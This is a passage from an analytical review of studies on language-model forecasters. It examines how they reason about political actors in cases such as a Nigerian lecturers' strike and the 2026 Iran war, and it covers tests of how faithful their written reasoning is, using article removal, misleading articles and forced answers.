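| Norms and protocols | 63% | 51% | 58% | 56% |
| Power players | 43% | 34% | 37% | 16% |
| Comparison classes | 39% | 34% | 37% | 24% |
| Pre-mortem | 38% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Hunting for information | 38% | 94% | 84% | 97% |

The most accurate system seems to pay the most attention to power players, but a dimension's share also depends on how often the others rank in the top three. Each explanation has exactly three top places, so the shares for all ten dimensions add up to 300%. Hunting for information took a place in 94% of Opus 4.6's explanations but only 38% of the stronger agent's, which left the agent more places for other dimensions. The expert forecasters who worked on the study judged that this dimension and another on updating did not allow a realistic comparison, and they left both out of the main chart.

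If we leave them out here as well, about 257 percentage points remain for the stronger agent and 200 for Opus 4.6. Power players account for 43.2 and 33.6 of those points, or 17% in both cases, compared with 18% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% for GPT-5.4. This correction is rough, because nobody knows which dimensions would have moved up to fill the empty places. But it suggests that the ranking method produced most of the stronger agent's apparent extra emphasis on power players. GPT-5.4's share is still lower, and the gap in pre-mortems remains, at 15% for the stronger agent and 5% for Opus 4.6.

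Liptay and colleagues conclude that better forecasters differ mainly in how much they consider their own blind spots and unlikely events. The format of the texts weakens this conclusion, because the stronger agent wrote its explanations to a fixed structure and the others wrote freely. The researchers say this difference probably affected the ranking. A structure that requires an account of how the forecast might fail would make pre-mortems prominent. The ranking also covered only the final explanations, not the research records, and came from a single model that coded its own explanations along with the other forecasters'.

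For three of the four agents, power players and comparison classes have similar shares (33.6% and 34.1% for Opus 4.6). These agents' texts give about equal prominence to decision-makers and past frequencies, as would be expected if the agents combine the two. In GPT-5.4's texts, however, comparison classes reach the top three about 1.5 times as often as power players. Prominence in the text does not show which had more effect on the forecast.

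### Choosing the forecasts to read closely

Experts have time to read only a sample of the written reasoning closely, and the choice of sample can distort what they find. If they pick the forecasts that turned out worst, they already know the outcomes, and almost any argument looks foolish once the event has gone the other way. But events with a true probability of 10% happen one time in ten, so a forecaster who gave such an event 10% made no mistake, even if the event happened.

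Liptay and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing Opus 4.6's forecasts with the stronger agent's. Their expert forecasters read 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts, made up of the roughly 5% with the worst scores and the roughly 5% that did worst relative to the stronger agent's. The stronger agent had no access to the outcomes either, so where it did much better, a better forecast was probably achievable at the time. The researchers also ran Opus 4.6 again and kept an error only if it appeared in both runs.

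Some hindsight remains in the comparison, because the outcome decides which agent counts as ahead. On one question about a strike in Nigeria, Opus 4.6 gave 72% and the stronger agent 30%. No strike took place, so their Brier scores were 0.52 and 0.09. If one had, the scores would have been 0.08 and 0.49, and the question would have counted as a success for Opus 4.6. Experts could avoid this by reading the questions on which two forecasters disagree most, whatever the outcome, and judging the arguments before they learn who was right.

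The experts considered most of the 130 forecasts to be of high quality, and they found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. The errors were of five types:

- The agent showed that an extreme version of an outcome was unlikely, and then gave too little probability to a milder version.
- It kept to a base rate after something had disrupted the process that produced it.
- It reached a very good forecast and then retreated to a more conservative one.
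- It misjudged whether political or business leaders would do what they had announced, for example by taking a threat as a commitment.
- It missed the main incentives that leaders faced.

The paper's summary describes misjudged incentives, misjudged follow-through and poor models of institutional processes as the dominant strategic failures. It gives no count for each type, so readers cannot tell how dominant they were. Liptay and colleagues say that the benchmark contains many questions on geopolitics and policy, which may partly explain why errors about leaders stood out.

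The experts found strategic errors in 24 of the 130 forecasts they read, or 18%. That share probably overstates how often Opus 4.6 makes such errors, because the experts read only forecasts that had gone badly, where errors should be most common. The 24 errors come to 1.7% of all 1,417 questions, but that figure is probably too low, since nobody reviewed the other 1,287 forecasts. Some of those may have been right for the wrong reason. For example, an agent that mistook a bluff for a commitment would still score well if the leader happened to carry out the threat. If one in twenty of the unread forecasts contained such an error, there would be 64 more. Liptay and colleagues expect that a fuller review would find strategic errors among the accurate forecasts too.

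### The Nigerian university strike

The Academic Staff Union of Universities began a two-week warning strike across Nigeria on 13 October 2025, after its 14-day ultimatum to the government expired. The question was whether the union would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and the end of the year. The warning strike had started two days before that period, so only a new strike would count.

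The research record shows that Opus 4.6 at first overlooked this. After reading that the strike was in its seventh day, it concluded that the condition for a "yes" had been met. Two steps later it noticed the starting date, dropped that conclusion and began to search for what would follow the warning strike. It found that the union's leader, Chris Piwuna, had threatened that any further action would be total, with "no going back". It also noted that the union would meet again after the two weeks before taking further action.

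Other articles gave mixed evidence. The union reported progress on five of its seven demands. The Nigeria Labour Congress, a federation of trade unions, had given the government four weeks to meet the lecturers' demands or face a strike in solidarity. Many branches had voted to continue the strike, and one report described the union as not yet ready to give up.

Opus 4.6 gave 72%, and 75% in a second run. Its explanation relied first on the union's announced sequence of ultimatum, warning strike and indefinite strike, and quoted Piwuna's threat. It added that warning strikes had led to indefinite ones in most recent disputes, including a strike of about eight months in 2022. It listed progress in the talks as a reason for doubt, but argued that demands dating back to 2009 were unlikely to be settled within weeks. It still mentioned the coming union meeting, but no longer included the point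 that any next step depended on it.

The stronger agent gave 30%. It also cited progress in the talks and noted that the union usually allows the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. The Labour Congress's ultimatum gave the union's leaders a way to wait without losing face. Nigerian universities also close for Christmas, when a strike would have little effect.

On 22 October, the union's executive council suspended the warning strike and gave the government a month. The national office denied rumours that an indefinite strike would begin on 21 November. The union had called no further strike by 23 December, when the two sides signed a new agreement, the first since 2009, with a 40% pay rise.

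Liptay and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.6 mistook a bargaining position for a commitment. This reading is plausible, and only the research record could support it, because a coder who read just the final explanation would not know that the agent had seen the condition and then dropped it. However, Opus 4.6 had some reason to expect a strike. The researchers quote Piwuna as saying that the union would meet to "decide when to begin an indefinite and comprehensive strike action", which, taken literally, leaves only the date open.

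It is also hard to tell which mechanism failed. The 72% forecast could have come from a poor model of the union's leaders, who gained from sounding more determined than they were. It could equally have come from a base rate from past warning strikes, combined with a surface cue, Piwuna's dramatic wording. The stronger agent's reasons are mixed too. A forecaster can use the usual pause after a warning strike and the Christmas closure as regularities without asking what anyone wants. The point about saving face is the clearest reasoning about an actor in either explanation.

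### The Brazilian circular economy bill

The other published case concerns a Brazilian bill for a national policy on the circular economy, an economy that reuses materials instead of discarding them. The Senate had already passed the bill, and the question was whether the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, would approve it between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The chamber had attached it to a 2012 bill, and approval of the combined package would also count.

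Opus 4.6 first read the chamber's official pages on the two bills. They showed that votes were repeatedly scheduled during 2025, each with a note that the session had ended before deputies reached the item. It then read a September article in which industry representatives called the combined text a "legislative monster". The text had more than 100 articles and included fines for companies of up to 4% of their gross revenue. The same industry groups supported the newer bill on its own.

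The agent also found evidence for a vote. Finance Minister Fernando Haddad had named the bill as a government priority. On 24 September, the government, the opposition and business groups had reached what the press called a historic agreement to separate the newer bill from the old one and put it to a vote. The president of the chamber, Hugo Motta, still had to approve the separation, and the formal requests were pending.

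Liptay and colleagues show from the record that the agent made 17 searches, nearly all about bill numbers, agendas and votes, and gave a probability of 30%. In its explanation, the agent weighed the agreement, the minister's support and the usual year-end rush of legislation against the pending requests, the failure to reach a vote at any previous session and opposition from industry. The agreement of 24 September, however, was meant to settle that opposition.

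The explanation never mentioned COP30, the United Nations climate summit that Brazil was to host in Belém in November. No search contained the word "climate" either. A group of environmentally minded deputies and senators had given the chamber's leadership a list of laws to pass as Brazil's legacy for the summit, and the bill was on it. The stronger agent called the summit "an exceptionally strong political catalyst" and gave a probability of 70%. The chamber approved the bill on 29 October, 12 days before the summit opened.

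The second run of Opus 4.6 makes this case more informative than the Nigerian one. In that run, a broader search found the summit, but the forecast rose only to 35%, so the first run's failure to find this information cannot be the whole explanation. Even with evidence of the motive, the agent gave far more weight to the record of missed votes. This looks like extrapolation from a base rate whose conditions had changed, since the government had let the bill wait all year but now had a deadline and a reason to meet it.

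The summit may not explain why the bill passed when it did. The agreement of 24 September had removed the main obstacle, so the bill might have passed in the autumn anyway. Liptay and colleagues attribute the timing to the summit, citing the environmental group's list. The list shows that some legislators wanted the bill passed for the summit, but not that this decided when the chamber voted. The explanation for the 70% also does not show that the summit led to that number, because the stronger agent combines several runs and adjusts the result.

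In Nigeria, Opus 4.6 trusted an announcement too much, and in Brazil it gave too little weight to a minister's stated priority, so a general instruction to discount what leaders say would have improved the first forecast and made the second worse. To get both right, a forecaster has to ask in each case what the speaker gains by making the statement and whether they would gain more by following through.

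### Five models on the 2026 war with Iran

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) gives a more favourable picture, based on a much larger event: the war that began when the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026. Li, Li and Zhou chose 11 turning points between 27 February and 6 March, from the announcement of the American operation to an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries. For each one, they gave five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) the news published up to that time. The pool of articles grew from 158 at the first point to 1,787 at the last, when the prompt held only the most recent ones. Each model answered the same 42 questions with checkable answers, once each.

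The researchers read all the answers, sorted the arguments by hand, and found that the models often looked past political rhetoric to incentives and material constraints. Before the first strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the American build-up was so large that President Trump would lose credibility if he withdrew without a concession. Several models declined to extrapolate from Iran's restraint in a 12-day war in June 2025, arguing that it was a poor guide to its behaviour now. When Iranian officials threatened retaliation without limits, the models generally expected Iran to aim at military bases, because indiscriminate attacks would invite an American response that could destroy the regime. Claude and GPT-5.4 pointed out that NATO's collective defence clause applies to attacks on members, and Claude added that some members would probably block a joint operation.

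The researchers also scored the probabilities for the 42 questions. The score is 1 − |*p* − *y*|, where *p* is the forecast and *y* is the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Higher scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.50.

| Theme | Questions | Average score of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to new countries and targets | 13 | 0.67 |
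| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |
| All questions | 42 | 0.72 |

This score rewards overconfidence, unlike the Brier score. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns 0.70. Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge that assertive models gain from this, and they advise against using the scores to rank the models. Average scores ranged from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Qwen and Gemini.

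The researchers put more weight on the difference between themes. They think the models can follow a chain from a closed gas plant to higher prices more reliably than they can interpret an ambiguous political signal. The results on individual questions partly support this. The models averaged 0.88 on whether gas prices would rise after Qatar stopped production. They averaged 0.34 on whether international naval forces would escort merchant ships, which depends on what several governments choose to do, but 0.84 on whether the American navy would. They did worst on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, averaging 0.18. The researchers recorded no withdrawal, so the models had given it an average probability of about 82%.

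Success on the economic questions is therefore weak evidence that a language model reasons about actors. It can predict that prices will rise when supply stops without considering any particular decision-maker. Some of the economic questions were also easy, such as whether countries that had lost their gas supplies would look for other suppliers. Each theme had only seven to 13 questions, all from one war, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.67 could have come from the choice of questions.

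The published scores can also be compared with the models' written reasoning. On whether Britain would join the war directly, Li, Li and Zhou report that Claude and GPT-5.4 both gave more weight to military facts than to the demands of opposition politicians. The British navy had withdrawn its ships from the Gulf, and the government had stayed out of the first attack. Gemini cited the opposition's pressure and rated involvement as moderately to highly likely. The scores correspond to probabilities of 18% for Claude, 55% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for Gemini, so GPT-5.4's forecast was much closer to Gemini's even though its written reasoning was more like Claude's.

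The models' answers to related questions did not always fit together either. Before the war, Gemini gave a 75% chance that the United States would strike Iran and a 65% chance that it would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. GPT-5.4 gave 75% and 60%. Both outcomes could happen if diplomacy came first and strikes later, but one consistent view of what Trump wanted should have led to probabilities further apart. Claude's were further apart, at 90% and 36%. The researchers asked each question separately, so the models may have formed a new view of Trump each time from whichever articles suited the question.

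Some of the reasoning came from the supplied news. Li, Li and Zhou quote Claude's argument that the earlier war had freed Iran's leaders from their fear of total war as an example of thinking beyond a historical precedent. But Claude attributes the same idea to an analysis in *Responsible Statecraft*, an online foreign policy magazine, in its answer to another question from the same date, on whether Iran would retaliate. The actor model may therefore have been the analyst's, and coders who look only for incentives in a text will credit it to the language model. Picking out a good analysis is still a useful skill, and human forecasters do it too. Iran's leaders had been the subject of expert commentary for weeks, whereas few analysts outside Nigeria were explaining the tactics of its lecturers' union. That difference alone might explain much of the contrast between the reasoning in this study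 and the errors of Opus 4.6.

The news also seems to have included later events. One question, set just before the strikes of 28 February, asked whether Iran would retaliate. Claude answered 95%, the highest forecast of the five, and its reasons included Iranian missile attacks that had already hit American bases, the death of the supreme leader and the appointment of his son Mojtaba Khamenei. The study's timeline dates the appointment to 3 March. Most likely, websites had updated some articles after publishing them, as in the leaks described earlier. The same appointment appears in another passage dated 28 February, which the researchers quote as an example of reasoning about how a new leader must prove his strength. Claude was therefore partly explaining events that had already happened rather than predicting them.

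Finally, the study had no stronger forecaster for comparison. The researchers developed their categories while reading, and they knew how events had turned out so far. Two of them extracted the probabilities independently, but they do not report checking how they sorted the arguments in the same way. The study does show that current models can write a detailed and often sensible analysis of incentives, but it is still unclear how often such an analysis determines the forecast.

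### Commercial interests and newer models

FutureSearch offers its forecaster to customers and keeps the system's internal workings private, as it explains in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). A study in which rival models misread political leaders and its own system does better is good advertising for that product. Because the workings are private, outsiders cannot check why the stronger agent mentions the climate summit or the Christmas holidays. But FutureSearch has published the 1,417 questions with their outcomes and the stronger agent's forecasts, so other researchers could run a new agent on the same questions, select the largest disagreements without looking at the outcomes, and have several people code the explanations.

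The exercise would need repeating for current models. On Bench to the Future 3, which covers questions from spring 2026 onward, FutureSearch (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.116 for Claude Opus 5 on yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.137 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. FutureSearch's own system scored 0.112. As single models improve, it becomes harder to find a reference forecaster that is clearly better, so selecting errors by comparison works less well.

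FutureSearch also examined the questions on which Opus 5 had its largest leads over the other models, to look for leaked outcomes. Most were questions with a deadline that Opus 5 had correctly forecast as "no". Such scepticism would have helped with the Nigerian strike and hurt with the Brazilian bill. It could come from a better sense of when leaders are bluffing, or from a base rate, since Bosse and colleagues found that plans announced by large institutions almost never happen within three months. A list of correct "no" forecasts is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

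## Removing and adding evidence to see what moves the forecast

Removing an article from a forecaster's prompt can help show whether the article drives the forecast, which reading the written reasoning alone cannot settle. If it does, the probability should change, and so should the written reasoning if it is faithful to the forecast. Anyone who controls the prompt can run this test without waiting for the outcome.

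### How to run the test

1. Run the unchanged prompt several times and record the probabilities and the texts. Their spread is the noise floor.
2. Remove one article, leave everything else as it was, and run the new prompt equally often.
3. Subtract one average probability from the other to get the shift.
4. Compare the new texts with the old ones, allowing for how much the old ones already differ among themselves.
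5. Put the article back and repeat with the next one.

Detecting a small shift in the forecast requires averaging many runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two averages of *n* runs has a standard deviation of *s*√(2/*n*). If *s* is six percentage points and each average covers three runs, that standard deviation is 4.9 points, so a shift of up to about ten points could easily be chance. With thirty runs, the limit falls to about three points.

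Lu and Zhang ran their Qwen2.5-7B forecaster twice with different random seeds to measure how much its forecasts vary by chance. The forecasts moved by six points on average, and 12% of them crossed the 50% line, even though each was the median of five samples. Tests that add an article need a second control, because any extra text on the topic may move a forecast. When Lu and Zhang added five articles that took no side, the average forecast rose by about four points.

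The test can also miss evidence that influences the forecast. If three articles report the same statement by a minister, removing any one of them may not change the forecast, even if the forecast depends on that statement. Detecting the statement's influence requires removing all three articles together.

### Removing articles from a small forecaster

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran this test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that the company Eternis trained for forecasting. The questions are open-ended, such as where a court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. The model reads a few news summaries, reasons in writing, and gives an answer and its confidence that the answer is correct.

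The researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, making 1,303 removals in total, and ran each prompt three times. They measured how much the reasoning changed by the overlap of words and character sequences, and subtracted the variation between runs of the unchanged prompt. The rank correlation between the size of the confidence shift and the change in reasoning was only 0.215, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the removals identically. Confidence moved by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between runs of the same prompt, so readers could not tell from the text that the missing article had mattered.

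The 23% is a rough figure because Sarfati and colleagues report a noise floor for the reasoning but not for the confidence. By the formula above, if single runs varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, chance alone would push about 35% of removals past the five-point threshold, which matches the observed share (460 of 1,303). Lu and Zhang's noise floor makes a spread of that size plausible for a small model. Some of the 107 cases may therefore be random shifts, which we would not expect the reasoning to reflect.

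Other features of the study have the opposite effect. The researchers tracked the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, so the test would record no shift if removing an article changed the answer from one court to another but left the confidence at 50%. A text can also change its wording without mentioning the evidence that mattered, so the other 77% of large shifts are not all cases of faithful reasoning.

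Still, the weak correlation is a reason for caution when auditing a forecast by reading its explanation. Probes the researchers trained on the model's internal activations tracked the shifts much more closely than the text did.

The results pool all articles, whether they report a minister's motives or the date of a football match. To learn about actor models, an evaluator would first have to separate these kinds of article. For example, one article might explain why a union leader needs a deal before an internal election, while another only repeats that talks continue. A forecaster with an actor model should change its forecast more when the first article is removed, even if the second is longer and mentions the expected outcome more often.

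### Adding a misleading article

Sarfati and colleagues also inserted one misleading article into the prompts for 489 questions. A language model then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned the article and how it treated the article. On 81% of the questions, the forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it. On 15% it mentioned the article but resisted it, and on 2.5% (12 questions) it adopted the evidence without mentioning it.

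This test and the removal test set different standards, which may partly explain why the model seems far more faithful here. A forecaster can name an article it has been given, but the influence of a removed article can show only in how the rest of the argument changes. The scoring here was also lenient, since a question counted as open adoption if even one of three runs mentioned the article. Of the individual runs that followed the article, 3.8% did so without mentioning it.

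Disclosing a source also doesn't show that a forecaster reasoned about actors. A forecaster that cites a report of a minister's plans may have worked out what those plans imply, or it may have followed the report's tone. Being misled by a false report doesn't rule out an actor model either, because a forecaster with a good model of the minister will still go wrong if it has false information about her intentions.

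These forecasters seem to lack a model of the people behind the news. Lu and Zhang showed a small forecaster the same articles under different publishers' names, and it gave them practically the same weight whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website. A person would ask who published a claim and what they stood to gain. The system's design may explain part of this result, because it condenses articles into bullet points before forecasting and may drop the publisher's name.

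Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that much larger models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, also tend to follow a single misleading article. Their written reasoning usually relied openly on the article and seldom included doubts about it. A genuine article changed only about a fifth of decisions.

### When the answer is in the articles

Eternis-Forecaster 8B answered 86–94% of questions correctly, depending on the question set, when the supplied articles contained the correct answer, and 26–33% when they did not. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model picks reliably from the possibilities presented to it, and they consider this desirable.

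The model may also be following a surface cue, favouring an answer because the article names it. Or the article may report a decision that someone has already taken, such as the venue of a hearing, in which case the model is reading the answer rather than forecasting it. Questions whose answers appear in the news beforehand are probably easier in any case. The researchers compared different questions instead of removing the answer from the same ones, so we can't tell which of these explanations accounts for the gap of about 60 points. A better test would use articles that name several candidates, where the wrong one is mentioned most often but the decision-maker's interests favour the right one.

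The gap does show how much depends on the evidence a forecaster finds, and researchers have begun to separate the effect of finding evidence from the effect of using it. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. Its developers took the sets of articles that the agent and its untrained base model had collected, and changed which model read each set. With the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was 0.058–0.060 better than the base model's. But it was 0.035 better when both saw only the question, so less than half of the trained model's advantage with the same articles depended on the articles themselves.

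Tao, Li and Fan (2026) ran a similar test on current models in *ForecastGym*. Every two days in September 2026, they recorded what four search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions, and later replayed these results to the models. Without articles, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 0.258 and 0.300 (lower is better), worse than a constant forecast of 50%. With articles, they scored between 0.217 and 0.244, while the market scored 0.176. Giving Gemini results from a different search service changed its score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst models with articles.

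For forecasts that were much less accurate than the market, Tao and colleagues then attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information the models lacked as to information they misinterpreted. A language model with access to the outcomes made this diagnosis, and hindsight makes it easy to find a missing fact that would have helped. Even so, the result suggests that a bad forecast about a government does not always reflect a failure to understand that government.

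Some failures were plain misreadings. In one case, which had nothing to do with anyone's motives, all the models read that limits on the Panama Canal allowed at most 226 ships in a week. The question required more than 225, so only a week at the full limit would have qualified. Three of the models still put the probability between 43% and 60%, while the market probability was 6%.

### Answers given without reasoning

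Another way to test written reasoning is to remove it. Sarfati and colleagues gave Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model from the same family, an already filled-in but empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer immediately. They compared these forced answers with those it gave after reasoning freely, running each question ten times under both conditions.

On the main test set, the forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions. On two other sets, built from Al Jazeera's news coverage, it matched on 64% and 56%. Stated confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions on the main set. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set, and by less on the others.

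Reasoning mostly made the model more certain of the answer it already favoured. It raised the probability of the leading candidate on about two thirds of questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. The correct answer was usually missing from the model's initial list of candidates, and further reasoning did not produce it.

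The 67% match between forced and reasoned answers is hard to interpret because the study does not report how often two separate batches of reasoned runs would agree on their most common answer. If they agreed on 95% of questions, reasoning would change many answers. If they agreed on 70%, forced answers would match reasoned ones about as well as reasoned ones match each other. Even at the least random sampling setting, only 66% of the 8B model's runs gave the most common answer, and that share fell to about 30% at much more random settings.

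Older models show a related pattern. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, start from a principle of rational belief. If you can predict today that you will be more confident tomorrow, you should be more confident already. It follows that a forecaster's current probability should not predict the direction of its next revision. The researchers test this by fitting the line

revision = *M* × current probability + constant

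to many steps of reasoning. *M* should be zero, and a positive value means that high probabilities tend to rise further relative to low ones. With a value of 0.04, a forecaster that starts at 80% will on average move two points further upward per step than one that starts at 30%.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, under three different instructions. For step-by-step reasoning on forecasting questions, *M* was positive in all 18 combinations and averaged 0.037. Combinations with larger values, meaning a stronger drift towards the extremes, also had worse Brier scores. Such a drift is not always harmful, since language models' first forecasts are often too close to 50%. Another model inferred the probabilities from the text, so the figures reflect how confident the reasoning sounded.

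### An actor model without written steps

A forecast that is fixed before the model writes a word could still come from reasoning about actors rather than from a base rate or a surface cue. The forced answer draws on the articles in the prompt, and the network could model the actors in the many layers of computation (36 in the 8B model) that process the whole prompt before the first word appears.

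Forced answering undermines the use of written reasoning as evidence. If the model gives the same answer without the text, it did not need the text to reach that answer. A convincing analysis of incentives in the text may have been composed to fit the answer, or it may correctly describe the hidden computation. The answers could also match because two separate processes happened to agree, as the five forecasters of the central bank did when they all arrived at 90%.

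The method is more informative when the evaluator also changes the case. Suppose the evaluator adds a rule that the central bank needs the finance minister's consent to change its interest rate, in wording that doesn't hint at the outcome, and the articles make clear that the minister would refuse. If the forced forecast moves towards no change in the rate, the network has used the rule without writing anything down. If only the reasoned forecast moves, the written steps contributed to the change and are worth reading. If neither moves, and both initially put the chance of no change well below certainty, the forecaster has probably ignored a constraint on the people it is meant to predict.

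The choice of questions also limits what we can conclude from the 1.9 points. Some of the questions in the data set are about which court will hold a hearing or which stadium will host the second leg of a football tie, and reasoning about incentives helps little with those. It could help much more with whether a government will give in to sanctions, but an average over all questions would hide this difference.

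### Errors that added news produces

News can also make forecasts worse in recognisable ways. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 prediction-market questions from the first seven months of 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts from before each question opened. They describe three typical errors:

- **Recency bias.** Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model first answered no, because the index was near a level it had struggled to pass and few trading days remained. After reading excerpts about record highs, it answered yes, wrongly.
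- **Rumour overweighting.** Asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model first answered no with 85% confidence, citing precedent and friction in making policy. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it answered yes with 65% confidence. They did not come into force.
- **Definition drift.** Asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, a model correctly said yes. Most of the news it then received concerned the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and it changed its answer to no.

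The tariff case bears most directly on actor models. The first answer included the obstacles between a politician wanting a policy and the policy taking effect. The second left them out once the headlines pointed the other way, as a forecaster that follows surface cues would. Opus 4.6 similarly lost sight of a condition in the Nigerian strike case. But the first answer could also have come from a base rate, since most threatened tariffs of that size never take effect, and a single flipped forecast may be noise.

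The totals show how uneven the effect was.

| Model | Correct without news (of 150) | Correct with news (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 94 | 99 |

GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did at least as well with news as without it in all six subject areas. The other three were less accurate overall with news, mainly on entertainment and technology. None of these differences is large for 150 questions, and each area had only 25, so one question changes an area's accuracy by four percentage points.

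The study's Brier scores are less trustworthy than its counts of correct answers. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, its score could have been at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Some confident "no" answers were probably scored as "yes" answers, as seems to have happened to GPT-5.2 on Kalshi.

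### How larger models revise their forecasts

A forecaster in use receives new articles over weeks, so a natural extension of these tests is to watch how it revises its forecasts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduced EvolveCast, a test that compares models' revisions with those of the crowd on Metaculus. It contains 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. All the models tested were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

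The models' revisions were much smaller than the crowd's, and often in the wrong direction. The best model matched the crowd's movement (up, down or none) in 35% of cases, little better than the 33% expected from random guessing. When the researchers asked only for the direction, without probabilities, the best result rose to 49%. Adding all the earlier news to the latest item mostly worsened the results of the two larger models.

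Part of this failure may come from the measurement. The models stated their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to express a shift of two or three percentage points, while any movement in the crowd's forecast counted. The researchers also chose each news item by its similarity to a comment on Metaculus, so the item may not have been what changed the crowd's forecast.

Current models revise better, though still imperfectly. In the replay by Tao and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept notes from one date to the next. Its revisions were on average 76% as large as the market's and went in the same direction 59% of the time. Without notes or its previous forecast, the same model's revisions grew to 124% of the market's and matched their direction only half the time. A model can thus under-react or over-react to the same news depending on what its scaffold carries over from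 earlier dates.

Notes can also preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank made its September 2026 decision, all four of the main models lowered their forecasts of a rate rise as their notes focused on softer inflation. The market's probability went up, and the bank raised its rate. The models may have treated the bank as a mechanism that responds to inflation, or they may have considered the committee and misjudged it. Removing the inflation reports and then the reports on the committee's statements would help distinguish between these explanations.

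*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) found stronger signs of anchoring. It replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day, and agents could revise their answers to 330 open-ended questions as articles arrived. GPT-5.5 ended with 24.8% of its answers correct. It got 31.2% right when it tackled each question afresh on the day before the answer was due, and 17.9% when no new articles arrived during the replay. GPT-5.5 clearly used the news, but did not make full use of it. Anchoring may not explain the whole gap between 24.8% and 31.2%, because the fresh attempts also let the agent concentrate on one question at a time.

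In a cleaner test of anchoring, the researchers started every agent from the poor forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not recover to the score for making no forecast, although they were told that their forecasts were scoring badly. The researchers also saw models treat their own earlier notes as established fact, which led to overconfident mistakes.

GPT-5.5 became more accurate as Goel and colleagues raised its reasoning effort, up to the second-highest setting, which seems to conflict with the forced-answering result. But at higher effort it also made many more searches and other tool calls, so its improvement combines reasoning with better evidence. Eternis-Forecaster 32B had the same articles whether it reasoned or not, so its 1.9-point difference measures reasoning alone. Research over several steps seems to help. In *Belief-State Management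 Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), one trained agent's average Brier score on ForecastBench questions improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded forecasts, although growing confidence did not always bring better forecasts.

Findings from small models therefore only partly carry over to large ones. Large models also follow whatever article they are given, and they under-react to news, though less than small models do. Ordinary news made small models' forecasts worse, but it mostly does not harm large models, since all four main models in the replay by Tao and colleagues scored better with articles than without. There is less evidence on whether the faithfulness findings carry over, because Sarfati and colleagues ran the removal test only on the 8B model and forced answering only on the 32B model. A larger model could do more of its reasoning before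 it writes anything, which would make the text even less necessary, or it could make better use of the written steps. Frozen collections of articles now make it practical to repeat both tests on a current model, with enough runs to measure the noise and with the articles sorted by whether they concern the people who decide.

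## Looking for actors inside the model

If a forecaster works out what a minister will do before it writes anything, its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text, should contain traces of that work. The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of typically several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then updates the lists using information from earlier tokens. The numbers at the last token of a prompt can therefore reflect everything in the articles.

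A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from these numbers. To build one for a minister's aims, researchers would collect many texts, label each one 1 if the minister wants a deal and 0 if she doesn't, and record the activations *x* at one layer. They would then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* in

probability that the label is 1 = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where the function σ turns any number into a probability. The model itself stays as it was. If the probe also labels new texts correctly, the activations contain the information in a simple form. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can push the activations along it to see whether the model's answer changes.

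### What would show that an actor model is at work

Reading a minister's aim from the activations would not be enough. The articles mention her aim, and the model may carry that information along without using it. Three findings together would make a strong case that an actor model drives the forecast:

- *Readability*: a probe can read the actor's goal or belief from the activations, including in cases with new names and new wording.
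- *Control*: changing that representation, while the prompt stays the same, moves the forecast in the direction that the new goal or belief implies.
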